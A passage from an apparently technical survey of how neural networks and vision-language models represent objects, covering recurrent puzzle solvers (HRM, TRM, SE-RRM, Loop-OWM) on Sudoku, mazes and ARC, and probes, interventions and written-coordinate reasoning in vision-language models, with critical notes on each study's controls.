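DeepObjectLog's concepts were less accurate than its sums. It identified the complete set of objects and digits in 85.2% of images with familiar combinations and in 65.5% of those with new ones. It therefore got the sum right despite an error in that set in at least 24% of the images with new combinations. Some of these errors may be harmless, such as taking an empty slot for a 0. Others may be the start of a reasoning shortcut, where wrong digits happen to add up to the correct sum.

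Colamonaco and colleagues also tested new rules. They trained the model to recognise poker hands such as a pair or a straight, using cards from ten to ace, and then gave it the rule for three of a kind. It scored 72.2%, while the model with logic but no slots scored 0.46%. The new rule depends only on whether the ranks are equal, so a model could apply it correctly even if it consistently misnamed them. The training labels also allow this mistake. If a straight means four consecutive ranks, swapping jacks with queens, or tens with aces, changes none of the labels. The result shows that the model can tell which cards match, but a rule about kings would be a much harder test because the model would have to identify a specific rank.

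Colamonaco and colleagues tested DeepObjectLog on photographs from COCOLogic, which sorts images into ten classes using logical rules about everyday objects. The model learned to name some of the objects without object labels, but it classified the images only about as accurately as a neural model with slots and no logic. The researchers didn't test either model on new combinations of those objects.

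## Small recurrent networks on mazes, Sudoku and ARC grids

People supplied the rules for DeepObjectLog and most of the other logic-based models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM; Guan Wang et al., 2025) and the simpler Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), each have to learn their rules from about a thousand puzzles. Both networks keep a separate internal state for every cell of a puzzle and revise it many times before producing an answer, so researchers can disturb one cell partway through and measure whether the effect stays within the same object.

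### Two states, updated many times

HRM turns each cell of the puzzle into a vector $x$ and keeps two more vectors per cell, a low-level state $z_L$ and a high-level state $z_H$. Two small transformers, $f_L$ and $f_H$, update them:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x)$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L + z_H)$$

In each round, HRM runs two cycles of two low-level updates followed by one high-level update. It then reads an answer for every cell from $z_H$ and carries both states into the next round, for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the answer with the correct solution after every round but doesn't trace errors back into earlier rounds. Within a round, it traces them only through the last update of each kind. Wang's team justified this by assuming that the states reach a fixed point, where further updates change nothing.

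TRM uses one two-layer network to update both states, $z_H$ and $z_L$. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that the two need not be seen as a hierarchy, because $z_H$ is the current answer and $z_L$ is working memory. TRM updates the working memory six times before each update of the answer, runs this cycle three times per round, and backpropagates through the whole of the last cycle. When Jolicoeur-Martineau returned to backpropagating through only the last updates, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

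The Sudoku training set has 1,000 very hard puzzles, each reshuffled in 1,000 ways that respect the rules. The maze set has 1,000 mazes on a 30×30 grid, with shortest paths longer than 110 steps. The third set comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where each task has a different, unstated rule. A task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids in which the rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The corpus has two versions, ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

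| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that answers in a single pass | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The version without attention learns a fixed set of connections between positions. This suits Sudoku, where a cell always constrains the same 20 others, but not mazes, where the relevant cells depend on the walls.

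In 2025, these scores beat those of many large language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models have since nearly saturated that benchmark. *Slots, Transitions, Loops* (Gao, Schölkopf and Geiger, 2026) lists scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.0% for GPT-5.5. HRM and TRM are therefore interesting mainly for how they work, which is easier to study in a network with a few million weights and a known training set.

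### Noise in one cell

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested whether information in these networks stays within objects. They added random noise to the state of one cell $v$ and measured how much the state of every cell $u$ changed at a later point:

$$A[u,v] = \|z^{\text{patched}}[u] - z^{\text{clean}}[u]\|$$

Interaction locality is the share of the total change that falls within the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(v)$ of the disturbed cell:

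$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} A[u,v]}{\sum_{u} A[u,v]}$$

On ARC grids, the neighbourhood is the object that contains the cell, defined as a connected group of cells of the same colour. In Sudoku it is the 3×3 box, and in mazes it is the part of the path within one step. The baseline is the share expected if the change were unrelated to the neighbourhood. These are the results for noise in the high-level state:

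| Task | HRM | HRM baseline | TRM | TRM baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | .373 | .026 | .580 | .026 |
| Sudoku | .374 | .111 | .193 | .111 |
| ARC | .619 | .384 | .754 | .314 |

On ARC, 62% of the effect stayed within the object in HRM and 75% in TRM, well above the baselines. The effect spread as the updates continued. From one cycle of TRM's updates to the next, only 43.4% stayed within the object on ARC, and on mazes only 3.9% did, barely above the baseline. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that each high-level update makes local changes, which repeated updates build into a solution for the whole grid.

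The ARC result is weaker evidence for object-level computation than it appears, because the disturbed cell counts as part of its own neighbourhood. The Sudoku baseline shows this, since .111 is 9 cells out of 81. A network that never moved information between cells would score a perfect 1. Suppose that a share $s$ of the change stays in the disturbed cell and the rest spreads evenly over the grid. With a baseline of $b$, the score would be roughly

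$$L \approx s + (1 - s)\,b$$

An $s$ of only about .38 would then be enough to produce HRM's .619 on ARC, and about .64 would be enough for TRM's .754. Miyanishi and Morimura also measured how sensitive each cell's high-level state is to very small changes, and found that the cell's own share on ARC was .537 in HRM and .681 in TRM. The two measures aren't identical, but these shares exceed the required values of $s$, which suggests that the disturbed cell could account for all of the excess over the baseline. For Sudoku, a further analysis left out the disturbed cell and grouped the effects on other cells by whether they share a box, row or column with it. The effects of noise were close to the random baseline in every group. A similar breakdown for ARC would show whether noise affects the rest of the object more than other cells at the same distance.

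The study tested already trained networks on 30 ARC examples each, HRM on ARC-AGI-2 and TRM on ARC-AGI-1, so their scores aren't directly comparable. It also didn't measure locality under a distribution shift or test whether networks with higher locality generalise better.

Miyanishi and Morimura then applied the method to MTU3D, a much larger model that locates objects in 3D scans of rooms, to test whether corrupting one object's features affected nearby objects more than distant ones. At the point where the visual features enter the module that locates objects, nearby objects received .479 of the effect, compared with a baseline of .359. When they restored features at each of the module's four layers, they found no locality above the baseline, even though the layers' attention favoured nearby objects. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a network does from its attention.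 Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that the pattern in HRM and TRM comes from their repeated updates, but MTU3D also differs from them in size, training and task, so the comparison can't show that repeated updates are the cause.

### Rules stored under a task number

When HRM answers an ARC task, it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the task and its variant, not the example pairs that show the rule, according to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. HRM has to learn during training which rule goes with which identifier, so its training set includes the example pairs of the evaluation tasks. This is legitimate because the test grids' solutions stay hidden, but HRM can't attempt a task whose identifier wasn't in its training set.

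To measure how much HRM learns from other tasks, ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the 560 other tasks in the original training set. Accuracy fell from 41% to 31%, so most of the score comes from training on examples of the same tasks that are in the test. Some of the 31% could still come from transfer between evaluation tasks.

ARC Prize also looked for the source of HRM's advantage over a single-pass network:

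- An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM, so the two-level design adds little.
- Adding a second round raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit arose in training. A network trained with 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time beat a network trained with one round by more than 15 points.
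- Training on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each task helped a lot. The original design used 1,000 copies per task, but 300 did almost as well, and 30 came within 4 points.

HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 41% on the public tasks. It could train on the hidden tasks' example pairs, but its designers couldn't have tuned it to those tasks. ARC Prize considers the drop to be on the high side of normal variation and sees no sign of severe overfitting to the public tasks.

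TRM also uses identifiers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced each identifier in a trained TRM with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero both times. This is expected from the design, because the identifier is the network's only information about which rule to apply. The result shows that the network needs more than the grid, but not that it represents the grid badly.

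Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier retrieves a stored program and the rest of the network runs it. One could test this by giving TRM a grid from one task with the identifier of another. If TRM applied the second task's rule correctly to the first task's objects, that would be good evidence that the rule is reusable. Roye-Azar and colleagues tried blank and random identifiers, but they scored the answers only against the original task's solution, so their results don't provide this evidence.

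They also found that voting across 1,000 transformed copies of each test grid contributed 10.75 of the 40 points. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first of TRM's repeated updates, compared with 40.50% after the last. At least in this version of TRM, repeating the updates seems to matter more for training than for working through a task step by step.

### One empty cell

Every Sudoku puzzle has the same rules, so HRM doesn't need an identifier specifying which rule to apply. A network that had learned those rules should find a nearly complete grid easy. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave HRM grids with only one row or one cell missing. HRM sometimes found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. On some puzzles with a single empty cell, it never found the right answer. It reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of such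 puzzles. HRM can even overwrite the given digits, since nothing in its design protects them.

This is a distribution shift towards easier puzzles. All of HRM's training puzzles were extremely hard, so it was rarely trained to finish a nearly solved grid or leave a solved one unchanged. On hard test puzzles, it did keep a correct answer once it found one, so a standard test would not reveal the problem.

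Ren and Liu fixed this by adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original failure was therefore due more to the training data than to any limit on what HRM can represent.

On hard puzzles, HRM's error usually stayed flat for many rounds and then dropped to zero at once. When it failed, its state had often settled at a false fixed point, where further updates kept returning the same wrong answer. Ren and Liu compared such answers using a count of broken rules:

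$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u) - 1\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over all rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. In the example Ren and Liu mapped, the number of broken rules rose slightly between the false fixed point and the correct one before falling to zero. A process that only reduced this number would get stuck at the false fixed point. Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimises it.

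One paper describes HRM as guessing rather than reasoning. Having the network solve each puzzle with the digits renamed in nine ways, then taking a vote among the answers, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Renaming digits doesn't change the puzzle, so a network that applied the same rules to every digit would gain nothing from this vote. Accuracy reached 96.9% with the addition of simplified training puzzles and a vote across ten saved versions of the network. But "guessing" seems too strong, because a network that solves more than half of the hardest Sudokus has learned a great deal about their constraints, even if it applies them unreliably.

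### Readable variables that the network may not use

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Rodrigues and Kang examined what HRM's two states contain. They first confirmed on Sudoku that repetition matters more than hierarchy. A transformer with one repeatedly updated state solved 51.4% of puzzles at its best, slightly more than HRM, while a single-pass transformer solved at most 0.4%. However, they used the test puzzles to choose the best of several saved versions, and a later version of the recurrent transformer solved only 25.4%.

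They then copied states from one puzzle into the processing of another. On Sudoku, copying the high-level state early on reduced the share of correct cells by 60.6 points and shifted the answer towards the other puzzle's clues. Copying the low-level state at the same step reduced the share by only 2.3 points. On mazes, copying the low-level state made between 43% and 56% of the paths invalid, while copying the high-level state had little effect until the last round. So the high-level state doesn't always hold the plan, despite its name.

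Linear probes could decode many properties of the puzzles, including which Sudoku cells broke a row, column or box rule (about 88% accuracy), whether a maze had a valid path (95.7%), and where object boundaries lay on ARC grids (82.0%). The ARC figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of cells lie on a boundary. If only 20% do, a probe could score 80% by always predicting "no boundary".

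To test whether HRM uses these properties on Sudoku and mazes, Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction from the activations. This did no more damage than removing a random direction. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Deleting the 50 most active features cut Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and deleting 50 random ones cut it by 3.40. Results were similar on mazes and ARC. In an HRM trained by propagating errors back through whole rounds, deleting features did much more damage, but the drop in accuracy was almost the same for the most active features (29.64 points) as for random ones (29.63).

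Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation widely across its activations. The results fit that view but don't prove it. If HRM still works after a property is removed, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't normally use the property, and the most active features aren't necessarily the most important. ARC is the most important case for the question of grounding. Objects can be partly read from HRM's activations there, but nobody removed the object-boundary direction, so no experiment shows that HRM uses them.

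### One rule for every symbol

The gain from renaming digits suggests building the symmetry into the network. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, did this with a network they call SE-RRM. HRM and TRM learn a separate vector for each digit. SE-RRM instead keeps a vector for every pair of a cell and a digit, such as "a 7 in the top-left cell". If the puzzle gives that digit in that cell, the vector starts at a learned value that is the same for all digits, and otherwise it starts at zero. One attention layer then compares cells, another compares digits within each cell, and both use the same weights for every digit. Renaming the digits with any permutation $\pi$ is therefore guaranteed to rename the answer in the same way:

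$$f(\pi(X)) = \pi(f(X))$$

This also lets the network accept digits that were not in its training data, so Freinschlag and colleagues could train it on 9×9 Sudoku and test it on other sizes. Each entry gives the share of puzzles solved, then the share of empty cells filled correctly.

| Model | 4×4 | 9×9 | 16×16 | 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0%, 29.2% | 63.5%, 86.1% | can't run | can't run |
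| TRM | 0%, 45.9% | 71.9%, 89.8% | can't run | can't run |
| SE-RRM | 95.5%, 99.2% | 93.7%, 97.6% | 0%, 52.0% | 0%, 31.5% |

SE-RRM's success on 4×4 puzzles is impressive because it had never trained on a grid with 2×2 boxes. On the two larger grid sizes, it filled in far more cells correctly than the roughly 6% and 4% expected from random guessing, but it didn't solve any puzzles.

In the 4×4 comparison, SE-RRM differs from HRM and TRM in how it encodes both digits and positions. SE-RRM encodes a cell's row and column separately, while HRM and TRM number the cells in a single sequence. The cell below is nine places later in that sequence on a 9×9 grid but four places later on a 4×4 grid, so any rule about columns that relies on this spacing will break. HRM and TRM might therefore have failed because of how they encode positions rather than digits. TRM with SE-RRM's position encoding would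 be a better control.

Freinschlag and colleagues ran a control on ARC-AGI-1 in which they matched TRM's settings to SE-RRM's. TRM scored 32.3% and SE-RRM scored 45.3%. But TRM scored 44.6% with its own settings, so the 13-point gap exaggerates SE-RRM's advantage. SE-RRM also does more computation at each step because it keeps a vector for every symbol in every cell. Its clearer advantage is that it needed less training data. It used only eight rotated and reflected copies of each ARC task, while TRM used 1,000 copies that also varied the colours.

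Two other results suggest that much of the gain comes from something other than exact symmetry. SE-RRM did only slightly worse on 9×9 Sudoku when each digit had its own starting vector, which breaks the guarantee of symmetry. On mazes, where a wall and a goal aren't interchangeable, SE-RRM also used separate starting vectors and still scored 88.8%, compared with TRM's 85.3%. SE-RRM's extra vectors and attention layer may help even when the symbols have different meanings.

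### Slots for ARC grids

SE-RRM separates symbols but not objects. Gao and colleagues' network, Loop-OWM, uses Slot Attention to give ARC grids explicit slots. Each slot starts from one of the ARC colours, so the same slot tends to hold the same colour in every grid of a task. Unlike HRM and TRM, Loop-OWM receives the task's example pairs and summarises them in a few vectors. It then updates the grid's representation $H$ four times:

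$$H^{t+1} = P^t H^t + \alpha^t R^t$$

The matrix $P^t$ moves existing content between positions, which is enough to shift a shape. Recolouring or filling a shape requires new content, which $R^t$ writes from the slots. The learned number $\alpha^t$ sets the balance between $P^t$ and $R^t$.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
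| LoopViT, medium | 11.2 million | 63.8% | 11.5% |
| LoopViT, large | 18 million | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| Loop-OWM | 10.6 million | 68.5% | 22.5% |

LoopViT is the closest comparison for Loop-OWM, since it is also a vision transformer with repeated updates but has no slots. Loop-OWM beat the medium version of LoopViT, which is about the same size, by 4.7 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.0 on ARC-AGI-2. HRM and TRM are poor controls because Loop-OWM was first trained on about 1,000 generated examples for each of 400 training tasks. Loop-OWM was also trained on ARC-AGI-1 before ARC-AGI-2. Gao and colleagues found that this helped on its own, so it could account for some of the lead on ARC-AGI-2.

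Gao and colleagues also tested Loop-OWM with only one of the two parts of its update. The combined version did best, which they take as support for using both movement and object-based corrections. But the version without slots could only move existing content, so it could not recolour a shape. A fairer control would write new content without slots. If it did as well as Loop-OWM, the benefit would come from being able to write new content, not from the slots.

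It is also unclear how closely the slots match objects. A slot that starts from red might collect all the red cells in a grid, even if they form three separate shapes. Gao and colleagues say the slots need not represent objects accurately and describe them only as a structured interface between the grid and the rest of the network.

Loop-OWM still depends heavily on training for each task. Before answering, it trains further on the task's example pairs and 50 transformed versions of the task. Adding learned vectors for each task made it substantially more accurate than relying on shared ones. So even with slots and direct access to the examples, the network does better when it can store task-specific information in its weights.

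### Local influence and learned rules

If Miyanishi and Morimura's finding that noise spreads mainly within objects held up after excluding the disturbed cell, it would be good evidence that the network's processing follows object boundaries, but it would be little evidence of which rule the network had learned. For example, an ARC task's examples might contain small red shapes and large blue ones, where only the red shapes turn yellow. The rules "recolour the red shapes" and "recolour the small shapes" both fit. Both could also produce the same locality score, because a network can apply either rule by processing one shape at a time, yet they give different answers for a large red shape.

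Some rules also require influence between objects. To recolour only the largest shape, a network has to compare the shapes, so enlarging one can change whether another is recoloured. A network that kept all influence within objects would get this task wrong. The most informative test would measure, on grids unlike those in training, whether influence stays mostly within objects when the rule treats each shape separately and spreads more between them when the rule compares shapes.

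## Vision-language models that point to objects while they reason

HRM and TRM receive each cell of a puzzle as a symbol, whereas a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, first has to find the objects. Its vision encoder, usually a transformer, turns the image into patch vectors, and a language model receives these along with the question.

In research on these models, "grounding" often means that the model writes an object's coordinates into its reasoning, as in "I find the knife at [81, 480]", where the numbers run from 0 to 1,000 across and down the image. This differs from object-level grounding, because a model can keep track of objects internally without writing any coordinates, and it can also write accurate coordinates but then not use them.

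### Which patches belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether vision encoders without slots still record which patches belong to the same object. Their probe takes the activations $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that they do:

$$p = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

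Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned. The probe has to multiply the two patches' activations because a linear probe can only add a score for one patch to a score for the other, and that sum can't represent whether the patches match.

On photographs of everyday scenes, the probe classified 90.2% of patch pairs correctly with the large version of DINOv2. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%. Accuracy was 84.2% for a transformer trained to classify images, 82.9% for CLIP, and 76.3% for MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden patches. A stricter baseline would be a probe given only the distance between patches, since neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. But MAE also receives each patch's position, so its low score suggests that distance doesn't fully explain the higher scores.

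In a test picture with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat, DINOv2's middle layers increasingly separated the individual objects, including the identical cars. Its later layers grouped the red cars together again.

Li and colleagues isolated the part of the activations that carries this information and shuffled it among the patches. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing the same part with its average over each true object raised the score to 37.0%, although this edit uses the correct outlines, which supply part of the answer. They say they haven't established a causal link between binding and downstream performance, and they tested only segmentation, not reasoning. Still, the probe results may help explain why DINOv2's ordinary patches performed about as well as slots when Kapl and colleagues used a large answering network.

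### Finding an object by its position

A language model that receives these patches still has to pick out the right object and retrieve its properties. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and it had to describe the remaining shape.

Attention heads in layers 18 to 21 seem to compute where the missing object is, and heads in layers 21 to 27 then seem to use that position to fetch its colour and shape. The position signal, called a position ID, identifies the object by its location without describing what it looks like.

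To test this, they edited the keys, the vectors that an attention head compares with its query to decide which patches to read. They averaged the difference between the keys at positions $A$ and $B$ over many images, then used it to exchange the two positions:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k_B - k_A], \qquad k_A' = k_A + D, \qquad k_B' = k_B - D$$

After the edit, the model should give the colour of the shape at $B$ when asked for the colour of the shape at $A$. The edit was 93% to 99% effective in the layers with the retrieval heads, depending on the pair of positions, and much less effective in earlier layers. This is strong evidence of use, because the edit had to produce one particular wrong answer and did so mainly in the layers where the mechanism should be according to the theory.

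Position IDs also explain some binding errors, in which a model attaches a property to the wrong object. These errors are more common when objects share colours and shapes, and Assouel and colleagues found weaker position IDs in such images. On 4×4 grids, the model described the missing object correctly in 79% of images with distinctive objects and 59% of images with shared features. Replacing the weak position IDs with an average from the distinctive images raised the 59% to 70%. On 3×3 grids, the same replacement raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for distinctive objects.

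The replacement always came from images in which the missing object was in the same place, so it gave the model the object's location. Even so, about half of the gap remained. The remaining errors presumably arise at another step, such as retrieving the object's features.

### Position information in the background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the source of the position signal in five models. They showed the models pictures of three objects in a line and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green one was. A linear probe could read each object's place in the line almost perfectly from the vision encoder's output at that object's patches.

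The interventions showed that the information the model uses extends beyond the objects, although the previous result alone would suggest otherwise. The team replaced the vectors for a red square on the left with those for a red square on the right of another picture, and did the reverse for the square on the other side, which swapped the position information but kept the colours. Editing only the squares' patches didn't reliably change the answer, but editing the whole vertical strip around each square, including the background, did.

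This result is hard to reconcile with the key edits, which changed only the objects' patches and worked almost every time in the same model. One study's questions identified objects by shape, while the other's identified them by their position relative to another object. Also, only one of the edits acted directly on the keys that the retrieval heads use. Neither difference clearly explains the conflict.

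When Cui and colleagues removed information about the objects' order from the vision encoder's output, accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance. The language model's middle layers had formed a weaker substitute representation of that order, this time on the objects' own patches.

They then amplified the position signal on photographs of complex scenes. This raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on left/right and above/below questions from 60% to 82% and corrected 54.5% of its errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. For Gemma-3-4b, it corrected 40.2% of errors, compared with 9.6% for random directions. The team chose the strength of the edit separately for each photograph, which inflates both models' results, but reports that the gains persisted when the strength was fixed in advance using other images. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of vertical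 errors, while those learned from vertical arrangements corrected 35%. The team interprets this as a shared code for order. This overlap also means that the edit does more than strengthen the relation in the question.

The probes and interventions in these experiments provide good evidence about vision-language models. The researchers' edit to the position signal also transfers from synthetic pictures to photographs, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that models with stronger internal binding cope better with unfamiliar images.

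### The case for written coordinates

Writing coordinates gives the model a record of where each object is, which could make up for weak internal binding. It also lets people check which part of the image a reasoning step refers to. Whether writing coordinates helps the model is a separate question from whether the model represents objects internally. *Readout is not Recovery*, a 2026 study of Qwen3-VL, separates the internal dimensions that support writing coordinates from those that support repair when the visual evidence for an object is damaged.

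Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, make the case for training models to write coordinates. They collected correct reasoning about 19,909 questions and used an image-segmentation system to locate the objects it mentioned. A small model, Gemma3-4B, first learned to imitate this reasoning. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it generated its own reasoning and received rewards for correct answers and accurate coordinates. For points, the accuracy reward for each object was

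$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the instances of the object that the model pointed to correctly, $FP$ the stray points and $FN$ the instances it missed.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Trained without coordinates | Trained with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.3% | 21.7% | 39.3% |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.9% | 4.3% | 11.7% |
| VSR (spatial) | 56.7% | 51.8% | 64.7% |
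| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 49.1% | 20.5% | 60.9% |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 25.4% | 14.2% | 39.0% |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 22.7% | 4.8% | 37.0% |

The gaps between the last two columns are very large, but the model without coordinates is a poor control because its answers kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning and it ended up worse than the untrained model on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coordinates stabilise training, which could be a benefit but isn't evidence that pointing to objects makes a model reason better.

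The gains over the untrained model are smaller but still substantial. Some of them must come from training on similar questions, since the training data drew on the training sets of VSR, SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial. The improvement on EmbSpatial is better evidence of generalisation, because the training data included no questions from it.

### Coordinates on larger maps

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, tested written coordinates under a controlled distribution shift. In their task, a player must cross a grid to a treasure without falling into a hole. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps between 3×3 and 6×6, with the treasure at most five rows or columns away. They tested it on maps up to 10×10 and treasures at least six away.

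The models learned to reason in different formats. Some described each decision in words ("the direct path is blocked, so I will move left"), some wrote the coordinates of the player, treasure and holes after every move, and some did both. One format followed A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. In the last column, all training and test maps were 10×10, so only the distance was new.

| Reasoning format | Familiar sizes and distances | Larger maps, distant treasure | Same map size, distant treasure |
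|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| Descriptions | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 75% | 36% |
| Coordinates and descriptions | 95% | 83% | 55% |
| A* steps in coordinates | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The choice of format makes a very large difference on unfamiliar maps but little on familiar ones. Most of the benefit comes from coordinates, and descriptions add to it only when the model also writes coordinates. Coordinates probably help because the model can read the player's position from an updated list instead of working it out from the whole history of moves.

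The extra benefit of descriptions is less dependable. When Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the experiment with three Qwen3.5 models, adding descriptions raised the score on larger maps from 50% to 66% for the smallest model but lowered it from 90% to 87% for the largest. The middle model scored 78% before any fine-tuning, higher than after fine-tuning with either format.

Giving the model every shortest solution to the same 1,000 maps, instead of one per map, also raised its accuracy from 55% to 85% when only the distance was new. But an accurate record of the state didn't help much with paths of an unfamiliar shape. On maps of familiar size where the shortest path needed five turns, which was rare in training, the model with coordinates and descriptions succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 46% for the A* model. As with Kapl and colleagues' oracle, the model had correct information about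 the objects but still depended on what it had learned to do with them.

All the results in the table come from maps given as lists of coordinates, so the model never had to find the player or the holes in a picture. When the model reasoned in descriptions, its accuracy on larger maps with treasures at random distances was 59% from coordinates and 29% from images. LatentUM, a model that plans from an image and generates an internal visual representation of the map after each move, solved 99% of familiar maps but only 4% of larger ones with distant treasures. The experiment is good evidence for writing down the state of a known environment, but it provides little evidence about pointing to objects in photographs.

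### Replacing coordinates with random ones

If a model relies on its written coordinates, replacing them with random ones should lower its accuracy. In *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several open models. The timing of the replacement matters because a model might write the coordinates of two objects and then "therefore A is to the left of B". Replacing the coordinates after the reasoning is complete would leave that conclusion in place, and the model could answer from it.

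They therefore replaced each coordinate with a random one as soon as the model wrote it, and recomputed the stored activations from the edited text so that nothing from the original coordinate remained. The model then had to continue from the random coordinate. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. V* tests the perception of fine detail.

| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V* | CountQA |
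|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR-7B-CI | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| TreeVGR-7B-RL | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| iVGR-8B | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepEyes-7B | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Yan and colleagues' model, coordinates added after objects | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Yan and colleagues' model, "looking at [coordinates]" | −3.6 | −2.5 | −4.2 | −3.9 |

Random coordinates barely changed the open models' scores except on counting, where two of the four lost about three points. The models could still use the image, so they may have found the objects again without the coordinates. Either way, the coordinates in their reasoning are a poor guide to how they reached their answers on spatial questions. This weakens the argument that people can check a model's reasoning by looking at where it points.

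iVGR's developers reported earlier that such models usually did better when told not to write coordinates, and they blamed errors in the coordinates. But if making every coordinate wrong barely lowers accuracy, as in this test, ordinary errors can't explain much of the difference.

Phrasing changed how much a model relied on its coordinates. Yan and colleagues trained one model to insert coordinates after each object's name and another to write phrases like "looking at [516, 472], I see a large, round cake". The second relied on its coordinates much more and was also better at counting. Reliance fell when they randomised some of the coordinates in the training examples, and randomising all of them shrank the loss on MultihopSpatial from 3.6 points to 0.15. As they randomised more coordinates, accuracy on CountQA fell steadily, but accuracy on spatial and perception questions hardly changed,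 so relying more on coordinates didn't make the model better at those questions.

### Training with and without coordinates

The same study includes the matched control that *Thinking with Visual Grounding* lacked. Yan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on 6,368 examples of plain-text reasoning, and three more on the same examples with coordinates edited in. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained with coordinates minus that of the models trained without them, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

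| Benchmark | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| CountQA (counting) | +3.6 ± 2.4 | +3.4 ± 3.3 |
| FSC-147 (counting) | +2.6 ± 1.3 | +2.1 ± 1.4 |
| V* (fine detail) | +1.0 ± 2.7 | +2.3 ± 2.7 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | −1.0 ± 2.1 | −0.9 ± 1.8 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | +0.2 ± 0.7 | −1.7 ± 0.9 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | −1.3 ± 1.3 | −2.7 ± 1.9 |
| VSR (spatial) | −0.2 ± 1.5 | −5.5 ± 1.3 |

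Coordinates helped only with counting. After supervised training, the models with and without coordinates did not differ significantly on any of the study's six spatial benchmarks, and after reinforcement learning the model with coordinates did significantly worse on three of them. Its score on VSR fell from 80.1% to 73.3% during reinforcement learning, while the other model's barely changed. Coordinates may not be the only cause, because only the model with coordinates was also rewarded for pointing accurately, and that reward could have competed with the one for correct answers.

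The supervised examples came from two sets of spatial questions, so that stage of training included no counting questions, yet coordinates improved counting. VSR and EmbSpatial were also absent from that stage, but coordinates didn't help on either. Whether coordinates help seems to depend on the kind of task, not on how far it is from the training data.

### Objects that are hard to describe

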